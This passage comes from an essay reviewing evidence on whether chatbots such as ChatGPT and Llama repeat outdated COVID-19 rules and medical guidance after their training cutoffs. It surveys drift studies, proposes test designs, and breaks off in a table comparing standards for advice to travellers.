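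Llama 2 would not necessarily answer a question about masks as if it were 2019, because the result is an average over thousands of questions about facts in tables, and in 2019 there was no COVID-19 rule to report. For a norm that has receded, the important figure is the size of the lag. A model with GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff of April 2023 and a lag of one to three years would answer as of some time between April 2020 and April 2022, almost exactly the period of the restrictions. Zhao and colleagues did not test GPT-4 Turbo, and ChatGPT's result shows that not every model lags by several years.

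### Fine-tuning and old labels

The same experiments are the best evidence that the age of fine-tuning examples matters. Zhao and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions and answers published in 2019. The tuned model did best on answers for 2017, and the researchers suspect this is because much of the information in the set dates from about then. Ordinary fine-tuning did not make the model's answers more recent either. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 that another group tuned to follow instructions, scored 19.1 for 2021 and 16.2 for 2022, slightly below Llama 2 itself.

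Something similar could have happened with COVID-19. A person rating chatbot replies in early 2022 would probably have preferred one that recommended wearing a mask on a plane, since federal rules required it. If enough ratings were like that, fine-tuning would have rewarded the advice, and the effect would have lasted after the rule ended. Developers' safety rules could have had a similar effect, because a model instructed never to contradict health authorities can only apply that instruction to the official advice it has learned, even if that advice has since changed. Newer fine-tuning data, which Llama 2 had, could equally make a model's advice more current. The number of COVID-19 ratings used to train any of these chatbots is unknown, so for now this explanation is only plausible.

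There is more evidence about classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into fixed categories, such as for or against vaccination. A classifier learns from examples labeled at one point in time and keeps applying what it learned. Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, used 11,893 labeled tweets about vaccines from July 2017 to October 2020. They trained each classifier on about a year of tweets and tested it on later ones. In early 2020, scores fell to about 20% below their starting level. The decline was uneven, since the same classifiers had recovered almost completely in autumn 2019. A simple classifier trained in August 2018 missed the drop in vaccine sentiment during 2020 that regularly updated ones detected.

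Suprem and colleagues trained misinformation classifiers on the first three months of a 25-month stream of pandemic tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell over time, and most of the classifiers ended up close to random guessing. The labels are a weakness of the study, because most of them came from other classifiers, which may also have been going out of date.

Mu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination*, got more mixed results from five sets of labeled tweets. They trained classifiers on either the earliest 70% of each set or a random 70%, then tested them on held-out tweets. On one set, a standard classifier's F1 score fell from 79.2 with the random split to 63.3 with the split by date. Two other sets showed little or no loss. Elapsed time alone cannot explain the difference, because the set with the large loss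 covers only November and December 2020, while one of those with little loss runs from November 2020 to April 2022. Some of the apparent loss also arises because random splits can put near-identical tweets in both the training and test data, which raises the random-split score.

These studies show that a classifier trained on labels from one stage of the pandemic can perform poorly at another. They are weaker evidence about chatbots. A classifier usually fails on later tweets because their topics and vocabulary are new to it, whereas the concern with a chatbot is that it will confidently repeat outdated advice. A closer parallel would be a misinformation classifier that flagged "you no longer need a mask on the train" as false after the rule had ended, but none of the three studies reports testing for this.

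Researchers could run a simple, direct experiment by fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained model on ratings from 2021 and another on ratings from 2023, then asking both the same questions about masks, tests and isolation. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

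## What did chatbots say about COVID-19 precautions once the rules had gone?

The published answers from 2023 contain less outdated COVID-19 advice than ChatGPT's training cutoff would suggest. Doctors and researchers asked ChatGPT hundreds of questions about the disease that year, and a travel reporter came across the subject by accident. They recorded a reminder about travel restrictions, some vaccine information that ChatGPT dated to September 2021, and several omissions of important events that happened after the training text ended. None of them reported an answer telling someone to wear a mask on a US flight because federal rules required it. This is only mildly reassuring, because few of their questions were likely to prompt such an answer.

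### Four kinds of answer

Old training text can show up in an answer in four ways:

- An old rule stated as current. Someone asks in June 2023 about a flight from Boston to Denver, and the chatbot answers that passengers must wear masks.
- An old rule with a cutoff warning. The chatbot gives the same answer but adds that its information ends in September 2021.
- A leftover reminder. Someone asks for help with a vacation or a wedding, and the chatbot adds a line about checking COVID-19 restrictions without naming any.
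- Ignorance of a later event. The chatbot has no information about a variant, a drug or a court ruling that came after its text ended.

Old rules and leftover reminders are both cases where a model repeats a norm as it stood near its peak, though the norm has since receded. When such an answer is wrong, it is usually too cautious, and a model whose training data ended in 2019 would not have given it.

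Missing information about later events is a different problem from repeating old rules. Information about a new variant or drug accumulates, so a later training cutoff should only help. Missing information may also make advice less cautious than it should be, for instance if the advice leaves out a treatment. A long list of 2022 developments missing from ChatGPT's answers would therefore be poor evidence that the model was repeating the rules of 2021.

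If a chatbot recommends ten days of isolation because its training text ends before December 2021, its answer could be classed either as repeating old advice or as missing the later change. It belongs in the first group, because the user receives the old advice and may act on it.

### Travel advice

The clearest leftover COVID-19 reminder appears in PAX News' *ChatGPT*, a spring 2023 introduction to the chatbot for travel agents. The reporter typed "Plan me a vacation to Europe" and gave July as the travel period. ChatGPT produced a two-week itinerary from London to Rome, then rewrote it when the reporter asked for something more luxurious. It also reminded the reporter to check visa requirements and any COVID-19 travel restrictions before booking, although the reporter's requests hadn't mentioned COVID-19.

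The reminder named no rule, so it was not false. It also had some basis, since until 11 May a foreign traveler changing planes in the United States still had to be vaccinated against COVID-19. It looks like a leftover because the request didn't call for it and the model's training text ended when such checks were routine. But this is one reporter's paraphrase of one conversation, so it can't show how often ChatGPT added such reminders.

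Ngiam, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence models for pre-travel consultation and advice*, got nearly the opposite result. They asked ChatGPT common questions about food and water safety, sexual health, vaccinations and malaria, and compared its answers with the 2024 edition of the CDC's travel-health handbook and another professional reference. ChatGPT did not mention COVID-19 vaccination until they asked about it directly. It then stated that its COVID-19 information dated from September 2021 and did not include current recommendations.

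This is the best documented case of a chatbot giving old information with a warning about its cutoff, but it concerns vaccines. Ngiam and colleagues describe no questions about masks, tests or isolation, and they do not date the conversation, which likely took place in 2023. The warning matters because a traveler who reads it knows to check elsewhere. They did not repeat their questions, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT gave the warning every time.

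### Vaccine questions

ChatGPT's answers about compulsory vaccination are one test of whether training simply left it in favor of whatever governments were ordering in 2021. For *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy* (Sallam, Salim and colleagues, 2023), two researchers separately asked ChatGPT the same six questions on 14 January 2023, about six weeks after its launch. Four were about the benefits and drawbacks of compulsory vaccination, and two were about whether ChatGPT agreed that COVID-19 vaccination should be compulsory, for the general public and for healthcare workers.

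Both researchers then rated the answers from 1 (against compulsion) to 3 (in favor). The average was 2.1, almost exactly neutral. ChatGPT listed herd immunity and lower costs as arguments for compulsion, and personal autonomy, religious objections and public mistrust as arguments against it. When asked whether it agreed with compulsion, it replied either that it had no opinions or that it could not agree or disagree.

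So a 2021 training cutoff did not make ChatGPT support vaccine mandates, but it could still have given outdated advice on other precautions. Text from 2021 was full of arguments over vaccine mandates, and a model trained on it could easily reproduce both sides. Fine-tuning may also have taught ChatGPT to withhold opinions on political questions while still passing on official health advice. It rejected every vaccine conspiracy theory that Sallam and colleagues put to it, so it was not neutral about everything. Asking whether vaccination *should* be compulsory also doesn't show whether a model treats an expired requirement as still in force.

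Sallam and colleagues published the answers in full, so they can be checked for outdated information, which the study didn't rate. In one answer, ChatGPT stated in the present tense that the WHO and other organizations recommend that countries consider compulsory vaccination for groups such as healthcare workers. It added that vaccination "can be seen as a legal obligation" for them. This is the closest example in these studies of an old rule stated as current, but it is not very close, because the answer named no country or law.

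In another answer, ChatGPT said the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were about 95% effective in preventing COVID-19. It gave no date for the figure, which comes from the original trials in 2020, before the Delta and Omicron variants. The other researcher asked the same question on the same day and got a more careful answer of 50% to 95%, depending on the vaccine and the variant. Both answers belonged to a group that the raters scored an average of 3.5 out of 4 for correctness, clarity and conciseness. Although the 95% figure isn't a norm, expert raters who can overlook an outdated figure could also overlook an outdated rule.

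None of these vaccine answers came with a warning about the model's training cutoff. ChatGPT gave its cutoff as 2021 only when the researchers asked about its sources, whereas Ngiam and colleagues received the warning along with the advice. Users may therefore have seen the warning in only some conversations.

*Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?* (Koh, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test, run on 18 October 2023, five months after the US emergency had ended. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, whose cutoff they give as January 2022, 15 questions like those hesitant patients ask. Two physicians compared the answers with the recommendations of the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines and judged them generally accurate. The main gaps had little to do with outdated information. For example, the answers did not account for the age limits for routine HPV vaccination or mention that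 some COVID-19 vaccines don't use mRNA.

We can learn little about outdated norms from the good result, because many of the questions had the same answer in 2023 as in 2021. For example, the measles vaccine does not cause autism, and mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA. Only one of the published questions concerns a precaution other than vaccination. In it, an imagined patient would rather avoid crowds than get vaccinated. ChatGPT agreed that avoiding crowds can reduce exposure, which is true whether or not other people still keep their distance, and then argued for the vaccine.

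*Medical knowledge of ChatGPT in public health* reports that ChatGPT earned satisfactory grades on multiple-choice questions about the pandemic, and concludes that the chatbot could provide the latest public health information. The grades cannot support that conclusion unless the questions cover recent changes.

### 487 questions from the WHO

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0*, collected by far the largest set of answers. They took 487 questions from the WHO's website, on topics including transmission, prevention, vaccination and travel, and put each one to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a new conversation. Two clinicians from hospitals in China, who did not know which model had written which answer, scored the answers from 0 to 5 against the WHO's own.

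The journal received *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0* on 8 June 2023. Unless the researchers repeated the questions during revision, the GPT-4 answers must date from the twelve weeks or so after that model's release on 14 March. The WHO and the US both ended their COVID-19 emergencies during that period.

| Average score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–5) | 3.47 | 4.15 |
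| Comprehensiveness (0–5) | 3.89 | 4.47 |
| Relevance (0–5) | 4.09 | 4.56 |
| Clarity (0–5) | 3.49 | 4.09 |
| Similarity to the WHO's answer (0–1) | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On the accuracy scale, GPT-3.5 scored about halfway between 3 (a few things are wrong or irrelevant) and 4 ("mostly correct"). GPT-4 scored 0.68 points higher, although both models had the same stated cutoff of September 2021. Most of that difference presumably reflects GPT-4's greater general ability, so the accuracy score is a poor guide to how current the answers were.

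The similarity score is even less helpful. A language model called BERT turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. "Travelers must wear masks" and "travelers no longer have to wear masks" share a subject and several words, so they could score as very similar even though they contradict each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss subtle differences in meaning.

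The paper gives no separate scores for masks, distancing or isolation. It does include one relevant example, a question about what to do if you have COVID-19 symptoms, where ChatGPT's answers were comparable to the WHO's. Its appendices contain the complete answers from both models, so a researcher could compare those on precautions with the guidance of spring 2023, when the CDC still recommended five days of isolation and masks in indoor transport hubs.

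A chatbot's answer could agree with the WHO and still not fit life in the United States, because the WHO advises every country and does not set US law. Suppose a WHO page recommended masks in crowded indoor spaces. A chatbot that repeated this would get full marks for accuracy, even if no US rule required masks and hardly anyone in those spaces wore one. A chatbot that correctly described American habits could lose marks for leaving out the WHO's advice.

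### Omicron and Paxlovid

The most obvious failure in the WHO test involved a later event, the emergence of the Omicron variant, which scientists first reported to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Neither model could describe the variant, though GPT-4 did somewhat better by listing the variants it had information about and describing possible mutations.

Sources disagree about GPT-3.5's training cutoff. Given this failure, the training data for the version that Wang and colleagues used probably ended in September 2021, as OpenAI's documentation indicates, because text up to January 2022 would have included weeks of heavy Omicron coverage. The January 2022 date in the October 2023 vaccine test could still be right if OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

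The missing information mattered more in practice in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (2024). Liu, McCoy and colleagues rewrote ten messages that patients had sent to primary care doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the first week of March 2023, and had several models draft replies. One vaccinated patient had just tested positive and wanted to know what else to do. The doctor asked when the symptoms had started, because that would determine whether the patient could take the antiviral drug Paxlovid. The replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't mention Paxlovid, although it had been available since December 2021.

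Patients have only about five days from the first symptoms to start the drug, so this omission could do more harm than an unnecessary reminder about travel restrictions. But it is not evidence of excessive caution, and it did little to hurt ChatGPT's overall ratings. Four physicians rated 70 replies to the ten messages without knowing who or what had written them. Of the 20 top-rated replies, 12 came from ChatGPT and one came from a real doctor.

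Liu and colleagues point out that when a guideline changes, a language model won't reflect the change until its developer retrains it, and then only if enough of the new text follows the new guideline. Retraining may also not be enough when a norm has faded, because older text can outweigh newer text.

Their study also includes an example from outside COVID-19 of an old practice persisting. A patient wanted antibiotics to take to Mexico in case of diarrhea, and one generated reply suggested ciprofloxacin, although current CDC travel guidance favors azithromycin. When the researchers checked the training messages, they found doctors who had prescribed outside the guideline, and patients who had asked for a drug they had taken before or who were allergic to azithromycin. Similarly, Ngiam and colleagues found that ChatGPT suggested either drug for traveler's diarrhea, even though bacteria in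 most regions are now often resistant to drugs like ciprofloxacin. Doctors' shift from one antibiotic to another is a fairly close parallel to a recommendation falling out of use.

### Tests from 2024 and 2025

Researchers kept testing chatbots on COVID-19 after 2023, and some of their questions were about prevention. For *Proficiency, Clarity, and Objectivity of Large Language Models Versus Specialists' Knowledge*, Bragazzi (2025) gave four chatbots a questionnaire about COVID-19 in pregnancy on 7 January 2024. GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot each got 32 of 33 items right, Google Bard got 31, and GPT-3.5 got 27. Two obstetrician-gynecologists and an internist scored the answers.

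Five of the items were true-or-false questions on general knowledge, including basic preventive measures. The chatbots apparently got all five right, since every error Bragazzi describes concerns pregnancy, birth or breastfeeding. But the answers to true-or-false questions about preventing infection tend to stay the same for years. If masks reduce transmission, they do so with or without a mandate, so a model could answer every such question correctly and still describe the rules of 2021 as current.

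*A Comparative Study of the Accuracy and Readability of Responses* (2025) has a more basic problem, because it treats answers worded more like the CDC's as more accurate. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbots Kimi and Ernie Bot on 53 questions from a CDC guide, seven of them about spread and prevention. A program converted each chatbot's answer and the CDC's into short codes, which are similar when the wording is similar, and compared the codes. Average similarity ranged from 0.59 for Gemini to 0.646 for Kimi.

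The CDC guide dates from August 2020, before the first COVID-19 vaccines and the transport mask order. Where the guidance had since changed, a chatbot could lose points for giving correct 2025 advice and gain them for repeating 2020 advice. The scores therefore can't be used to detect outdated norms. A test for that would need reference answers that were current on the day the questions were asked.

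### How to test it directly

None of these studies asked a chatbot about masks, distancing or isolation after May 2023 and checked the answer against the US rules of that day. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, stay the same after release, so researchers can still question models from 2021 or 2022 long after companies have withdrawn their own. They would need models with cutoffs in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. If each model simply answered as of its cutoff, the results would look like this:

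| Question about the United States | 2019 | Sept 2021 | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must I wear a mask on a plane? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Must I test negative before flying in from abroad? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How long should I isolate with COVID-19? | No basis for an answer | Ten days | Five days, then five with a mask | Until symptoms are improving and 24 hours have passed without fever |
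| Is there an antiviral pill for COVID-19? | No basis for an answer | None listed | Yes, Paxlovid | Yes, Paxlovid |

The 2021 model should do worst on the questions about masks and flight tests, because those rules were introduced and later dropped. The isolation question should show whether the 2019 model's correct answers are luck. The Paxlovid question is a control, because a 2021 model that did worst on every question might just be a weak model. Knowledge of the drug only accumulates, so the 2021 model should do no worse on that question than the 2019 model.

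Researchers should ask each question in three forms. The first has no date, as most users would type it. The second states a date, such as June 2023, so that an older model can say the rule may have changed. The third asks about history, such as when the United States stopped requiring masks on planes. If a model correctly answers April 2022 to the history question but still tells a traveler that the law requires a mask, it has learned the newer information but isn't using it. Zhao and colleagues found that pattern in Llama 2's answers to questions about facts in tables. A model that gets both questions wrong may never have learned that the order ended.

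Researchers would also need to ask each question perhaps 20 times, because ChatGPT's answers about vaccine effectiveness varied so much within a single day. Graders who don't know which model produced an answer could then use a dated list of rules to mark it as correct or as one of the four kinds above.

Models from 2019 can't hold a useful conversation, so comparing them fairly requires a simpler measure. Researchers could give every model the start of a sentence, such as "On US flights, masks are", and compare the probabilities of two possible next words:

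s = ln(P("required") / P("optional"))

A positive score means the model gives "required" a higher probability than "optional", and a negative score means the reverse. Scoring a model before and after fine-tuning would show whether the fine-tuning had moved it toward the older rule. One model per cutoff would not be enough, because models from different developers also differ in size and training text.

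No official list records social norms, so chatbots' answers about them have to be compared with something else, such as surveys. *Endorsements vs. information* reports survey experiments from June and September 2021 that asked Americans whether everyone should keep wearing masks in public places a little longer, everyone should stop, or vaccinated people could go without. Researchers could give models the same three options and compare the answers with what people thought at the time. Later surveys with similar wording could extend the comparison to the years after the mandates.

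Open-weight models are still only a substitute for ChatGPT, which most people were using. For ChatGPT's models, the best source is probably a public archive of dated, real conversations, such as WildChat. Researchers could search it for users who asked about masks, tests or isolation from mid-2023 onward, and for leftover reminders about COVID-19 precautions in answers about trips, weddings and parties where the user had not mentioned the disease.

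The second search needs to count all such answers, including those without a reminder, because a few striking examples can't show how common reminders were. If *n* comparable answers contained no reminders, the true rate would probably be below 3/*n*, or about 0.3% for 1,000 answers. People who contribute their chats to an archive are not typical users, and someone would have to remove requests for stories set in 2020 and questions about other countries. But the reporter's European vacation could then be considered alongside many other cases.

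## Do models with later cutoffs get changed COVID-19 guidance right?

Models with later cutoffs mostly get changed guidance on COVID-19 treatment right. One experiment asked models with cutoffs before and after a change in official advice the same questions. The three models with later cutoffs answered more than 90% correctly, and the two with earlier cutoffs did significantly worse. It is less certain that the later cutoffs caused the difference. The questions were about drugs, not masks or isolation.

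### Two versions of one guideline

The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) publishes a guideline on treating COVID-19 and revises it as the evidence and the virus change. The 2025 experiment, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, compared the versions of 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023. The researchers extracted the differences, recommendation by recommendation, and used a program to turn them into 363 multiple-choice questions. Every model got the same prompts, under settings meant to make its answers repeatable.

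The five models come from OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama series. The number in a Llama model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The table's cutoffs for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), which collected them from public documentation.

| Model | Cutoff | Score on the 363 questions |
|---|---|---|
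| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sept 2021 | Significantly lower |
| Llama 2 13B | Sept 2022 | Significantly lower |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Over 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Over 90% |
| GPT-5 | Presumed later than June 2023 | Over 90% |

The abstract does not quantify how far the older models fell behind. A June 2026 version, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), repeats the results and also warns that people may trust fluent but outdated answers too much.

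### Recency or ability?

The researchers conclude that "temporal coverage, not mere parameter count" drives the gain. The results support this, since the pattern appears in both model families, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 performed similarly even though GPT-5 is more capable.

But every model with a later cutoff is also a better model. Llama 3.3 70B's cutoff is fifteen months later than Llama 2 13B's, and it is more than five times the size. The experiment has no strong model with an early cutoff or weak model with a late one, so it can't separate the effect of the cutoff from the effect of model quality. The newer models may have similar top scores only because they had run out of room to improve. Vladika and colleagues had two people check 100 of their own machine-written medical questions, and 8% had the wrong answer marked as correct. If the IDSA questions had a similar error rate, even a perfect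 model would score only about 92%.

Machine-written questions can also reveal the answer, for example when the correct option is longer or more carefully qualified than the others. More capable models are better at noticing such clues, whatever their cutoff.

The cutoffs are another weak point, because the researchers assumed them, and a model's effective cutoff can differ from the stated one. The researchers report that accuracy rose sharply only when a model's training period included the newer guideline. But no model in the table has a cutoff between September 2022 and October 2023, so a steady rise over those thirteen months would look the same as a jump in June 2023.

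Other evidence favors a steady rise. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's cutoff. A model may also learn advice before a guideline includes it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes followed recommendations published after its release. One likely reason is that similar advice had appeared years earlier. Paxlovid had been available for nine months when Llama 2's pretraining text ended, so Llama 2 could have learned about it without seeing the 2023 guideline.

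### How to separate the two causes

The simplest addition would be control questions about recommendations that are the same in both versions of the guideline. Let C be a model's accuracy on changed advice and U its accuracy on unchanged advice. Then

recency effect = (C_new − C_old) − (U_new − U_old)

The second bracket estimates the newer model's gain from general ability. Suppose an older model scores 55% on changed advice and 80% on unchanged advice, and a newer one scores 92% and 94%. The newer model gains 37 points on changed advice and 14 on unchanged advice, so the estimated gain from recency is the difference, 23 points. This estimate would be too high if the unchanged questions were so easy that the newer model had little room to improve on them.

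Adding Llama 2 70B would help too. It has the same stated cutoff as Llama 2 13B, so a difference between them would reflect size. It is also the same size as Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing those two would hold size constant, although they differ in more than their cutoffs. The cleanest test would be to continue training one model on text from after June 2023 and question it before and after that training, much as Loureiro and colleagues did with tweets.

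In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, researchers wrote five hepatitis B patient cases for which the WHO's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. A few days after the 2024 guideline came out, they gave the cases to GPT-4, once with the guideline's text and once without. Seven physicians assessed the answers. Agreement with the 2024 guideline was 51% without the text and 91% with it. The model was the same both times, so missing information must explain most of that gap. Five cases are very few, though, and following a document in the prompt is easier than recalling it from training.

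### A treatment that came and went

Monoclonal antibodies against COVID-19 came into use and then fell out of use, much as mask rules did. These laboratory-made proteins block the virus, and none existed for this disease in 2019. Hurt and Wheatley (2021) report in *Neutralizing Antibody Therapeutics for COVID-19* that by April 2021 US regulators had authorized two combinations and one single antibody for outpatients at high risk of severe illness. *The COVID-19 Vaccines* records that guidance from the National Institutes of Health also named antibodies for these patients.

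*The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee* reports that by August 2023 all the antibodies once used to treat or prevent early COVID-19 had lost their US authorization because variants had become resistant to them. According to the summary in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the CDC and IDSA outpatient guideline lists Paxlovid, remdesivir and molnupiravir as options for high-risk patients and includes no antibodies.

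In the earlier notation, n was 0 in 2019, high in 2021 and 0 again by August 2023. A model answering as of September 2021 might recommend an antibody that no longer worked. One answering as of 2019 would avoid this mistake only because n happened to return to its 2019 value.

The guideline has changed again since then, so anyone repeating the experiment today would need a new answer key. *2025 Clinical Practice Guideline Update by the Infectious Diseases Society of America* (2025) covers pemivibart, a newer antibody for prevention before exposure, and a companion update (2026) covers antiviral drugs.

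Treatment questions are still an easier test than questions about social norms that have faded. When an antibody stopped working, regulators withdrew it and guideline writers removed it, so a model could learn from documents that its use had ended. Documents rarely record the end of a social norm. A treatment question also has one right answer for a given patient, while the right advice about masks at a dinner party depends on the guests. And a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would add an outdated COVID-19 reminder to its answer, because the model can only pick from the options.

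### Other medical advice that changed

The same models do much worse on less famous topics. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, had changed its answer. Most of the changes came before 2023, and so before the models' cutoffs. All eight models still gave the outdated answer to between 32% and 41% of the questions, including 39.4% for GPT-4o and 32.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

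In these tests, the models chose from three answers (supported, refuted or not enough information), so random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time. The results therefore mainly show that the models lacked current information, and are only weak evidence of a bias toward the outdated answers.

These are easier to tell apart with Guan and colleagues' questions, each of which offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and one of the other wrong answers 2.9%. Outdated advice therefore made up 84% of its wrong choices, compared with the third expected from random picking. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the share was 55%. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are outdated advice.

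Models usually know newer advice better than older advice. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for the current version. The COVID-19 score of over 90% may reflect how much people wrote about the disease, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that popular topics are easier to update.

The newest models in any of these tests are three versions of GPT-5.6, which were among the 14 models tested in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The test used 1,709 real guideline revisions. The models received an old recommendation along with passages from the updated guideline, and had to give the current recommendation. GPT-5 was the main grader. The strongest version of GPT-5.6, Sol, reflected the change in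 98.0% of its answers but included every clinically important part of it in only 77.9%.

Because Zeng and colleagues supplied the new text, they could measure the effect of size without relying on what each model had learned. The share of complete answers rose from 50.7% with Llama 3.1 8B to 59.6% with the 70B version, and from 58.5% with Alibaba's Qwen3 4B to 63.2% with the 32B version. Size therefore helps a model use new guidance even when recency plays no part, so later cutoffs may not explain all of the gain on the IDSA questions.

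The results by type of change are the most relevant to masks. Qwen3 4B did best on removed recommendations, where 72.0% of its answers were complete, and worst on replaced ones, where 41.1% were. It wrongly kept old content in 10.7% of answers where a recommendation had become stronger or weaker, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had added something new. A model might therefore handle "the mask order has ended" fairly well and "the order has ended, but CDC still recommends masks" less well. This analogy is only suggestive, because the guidelines were clinical and the model was given the new text.

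### The medical drift benchmark

A model can also go wrong by agreeing with whatever advice a user describes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, using 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each recommendation, they wrote a version that contradicted it by changing an age limit, a diagnostic threshold, the way care is delivered, the strength of the advice or the treatment. They then used a language model to write 11 patient scenarios for each version, one neutral and ten with different complications, such as a patient who had diagnosed himself. This produced 4,290 scenarios.

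Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, correctly endorsing 90% of the current advice but correctly rejecting only 39.5% of the altered advice. Its average across the two kinds was 65%, compared with the 50% a model would get by endorsing everything. Qwen2.5 72B endorsed 92% of the current advice and rejected 27.8% of the altered advice. The small Ministral 8B rejected 80% of the altered advice, but it seems to have rejected a lot of good advice too. Its average was no higher than the third-placed model's 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice.

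Wu and colleagues described the altered advice as "pseudo-outdated", but they had invented it, so if GPT-4o accepts a made-up threshold, it isn't reproducing an old guideline. In a later version of the paper, published in November 2025, they renamed the benchmark from DriftMedQA to ConflictMedQA and called the altered advice "incorrect" in the abstract, which is more accurate. The benchmark includes no COVID-19 questions. It measures how readily models accept plausible bad advice, which could still matter for somebody who asks, "I should isolate for ten days, right?"

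Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was retrieval, in which a program searched the 195 current recommendations for the two closest to the scenario and added them to the prompt. The second was preference tuning, a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of replies. If p is the probability that the tuned model gives a reply and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it, the training increases

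ln(p/p₀) for the reply endorsing current advice − ln(p/p₀) for the reply endorsing altered advice

The model therefore learns to favor one version and avoid the other. Wu and colleagues tried this on only three of the smaller models.

They also measured how often models contradicted themselves. The conflict ratio, for which lower is better, is the number of pairs in which a model endorsed both versions divided by the number in which it endorsed at least one.

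| Conflict ratio | Llama 3 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Retrieval only | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Preference tuning only | 0.43 | Below 0.34 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Retrieval made every model tested with it more likely to endorse current advice, but made these two worse at rejecting altered advice. They may have treated a passage on the right topic as support for whatever the scenario proposed. Combining the two remedies worked best for all three models given both.

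These conditions were favorable because the search collection contained only current recommendations, including the right one for every scenario, and the tuning continued until the model had memorized all 195 pairs. The results show that a small model, once given corrections, can apply them in new scenarios, but not that those corrections would improve its answers about other recommendations. For COVID-19, developers would have to know which rules had lapsed and write a correction for each.

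### The 2024 isolation guidance

Nobody appears to have published a test of 2025 or 2026 models on CDC's March 2024 isolation guidance, or on the mask and flight-testing rules that ended in 2022. *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* (Abosi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. It put 31 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, between December 2023 and January 2024, shortly before the isolation guidance changed. Staff had asked the infection-prevention team at a University of Iowa hospital these questions in 2022.

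GPT-4 did best, with 98.9% of its ratings counted as accurate, but the threshold was low. A score of 3 out of 5 was enough, which the scale defines as about equally correct and incorrect. The three graders also compared the answers with the hospital's own policies, and rules for isolating patients on a ward can differ from CDC's advice to someone sick at home. When Abosi and colleagues added an instruction to follow CDC guidelines, GPT-4's figure fell to 97.9%.

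## Was cautious advice wrong once the mandates had ended?

Cautious advice was wrong in 2023 when it misstated the law. When it only suggested a precaution, whether it was wrong depends on who was asking and what they wanted to know. The argument for calling all of it wrong is short:

1. The rules of 2021 had lapsed by the middle of 2023.
2. Advice should follow the rules currently in force.
3. So advice based on the rules of 2021 misleads people.

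The mandates had ended, but some official advice about masks and isolation remained in place after the US emergency was over. Someone who treated every precaution as expired would have been wrong about that advice.

The second premise is harder to defend. No law requires sunscreen at the beach, but a doctor who recommends it has not made a mistake. If advice could only repeat the rules, it would have been wrong to suggest a mask in March 2020, a few weeks before the CDC did. The premise does hold for statements about what the rules require, which must match the rules in force on the day someone asks.

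Whether the conclusion follows therefore depends on the wording. Suppose someone asks about a domestic flight in June 2023 and gets one of these replies:

- "Masks are required on planes." This is false, and no view about the value of masks can rescue it.
- "Don't forget your mask." This makes no claim about the law, but most readers would infer that they needed one, so it is misleading.
- "Masks are optional now, but consider one if you're at higher risk." This is neither false nor misleading.

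A model with a 2021 cutoff could produce the suggestion in the third reply, though probably not the words "optional now". Outdated training text can therefore make a model's statement about the law wrong without making its health advice wrong.

### Four standards and four travelers

There are at least four standards for judging such advice: the law, official recommendations, common practice, and the user's own risk. In the summer of 2021, they mostly led to the same advice about masks on planes. By June 2023, they often led to different advice, as the examples of four imagined users show.

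| User in June 2023 | Law | Official recommendation | Common practice | Own risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy US air traveler | No mask required | CDC still recommends masks in indoor transport hubs | Few people wear one | Low |
| Transplant patient | No mask required | Mask indoors when local COVID-19 hospital admissions are above a low level | Few people wear one | High |
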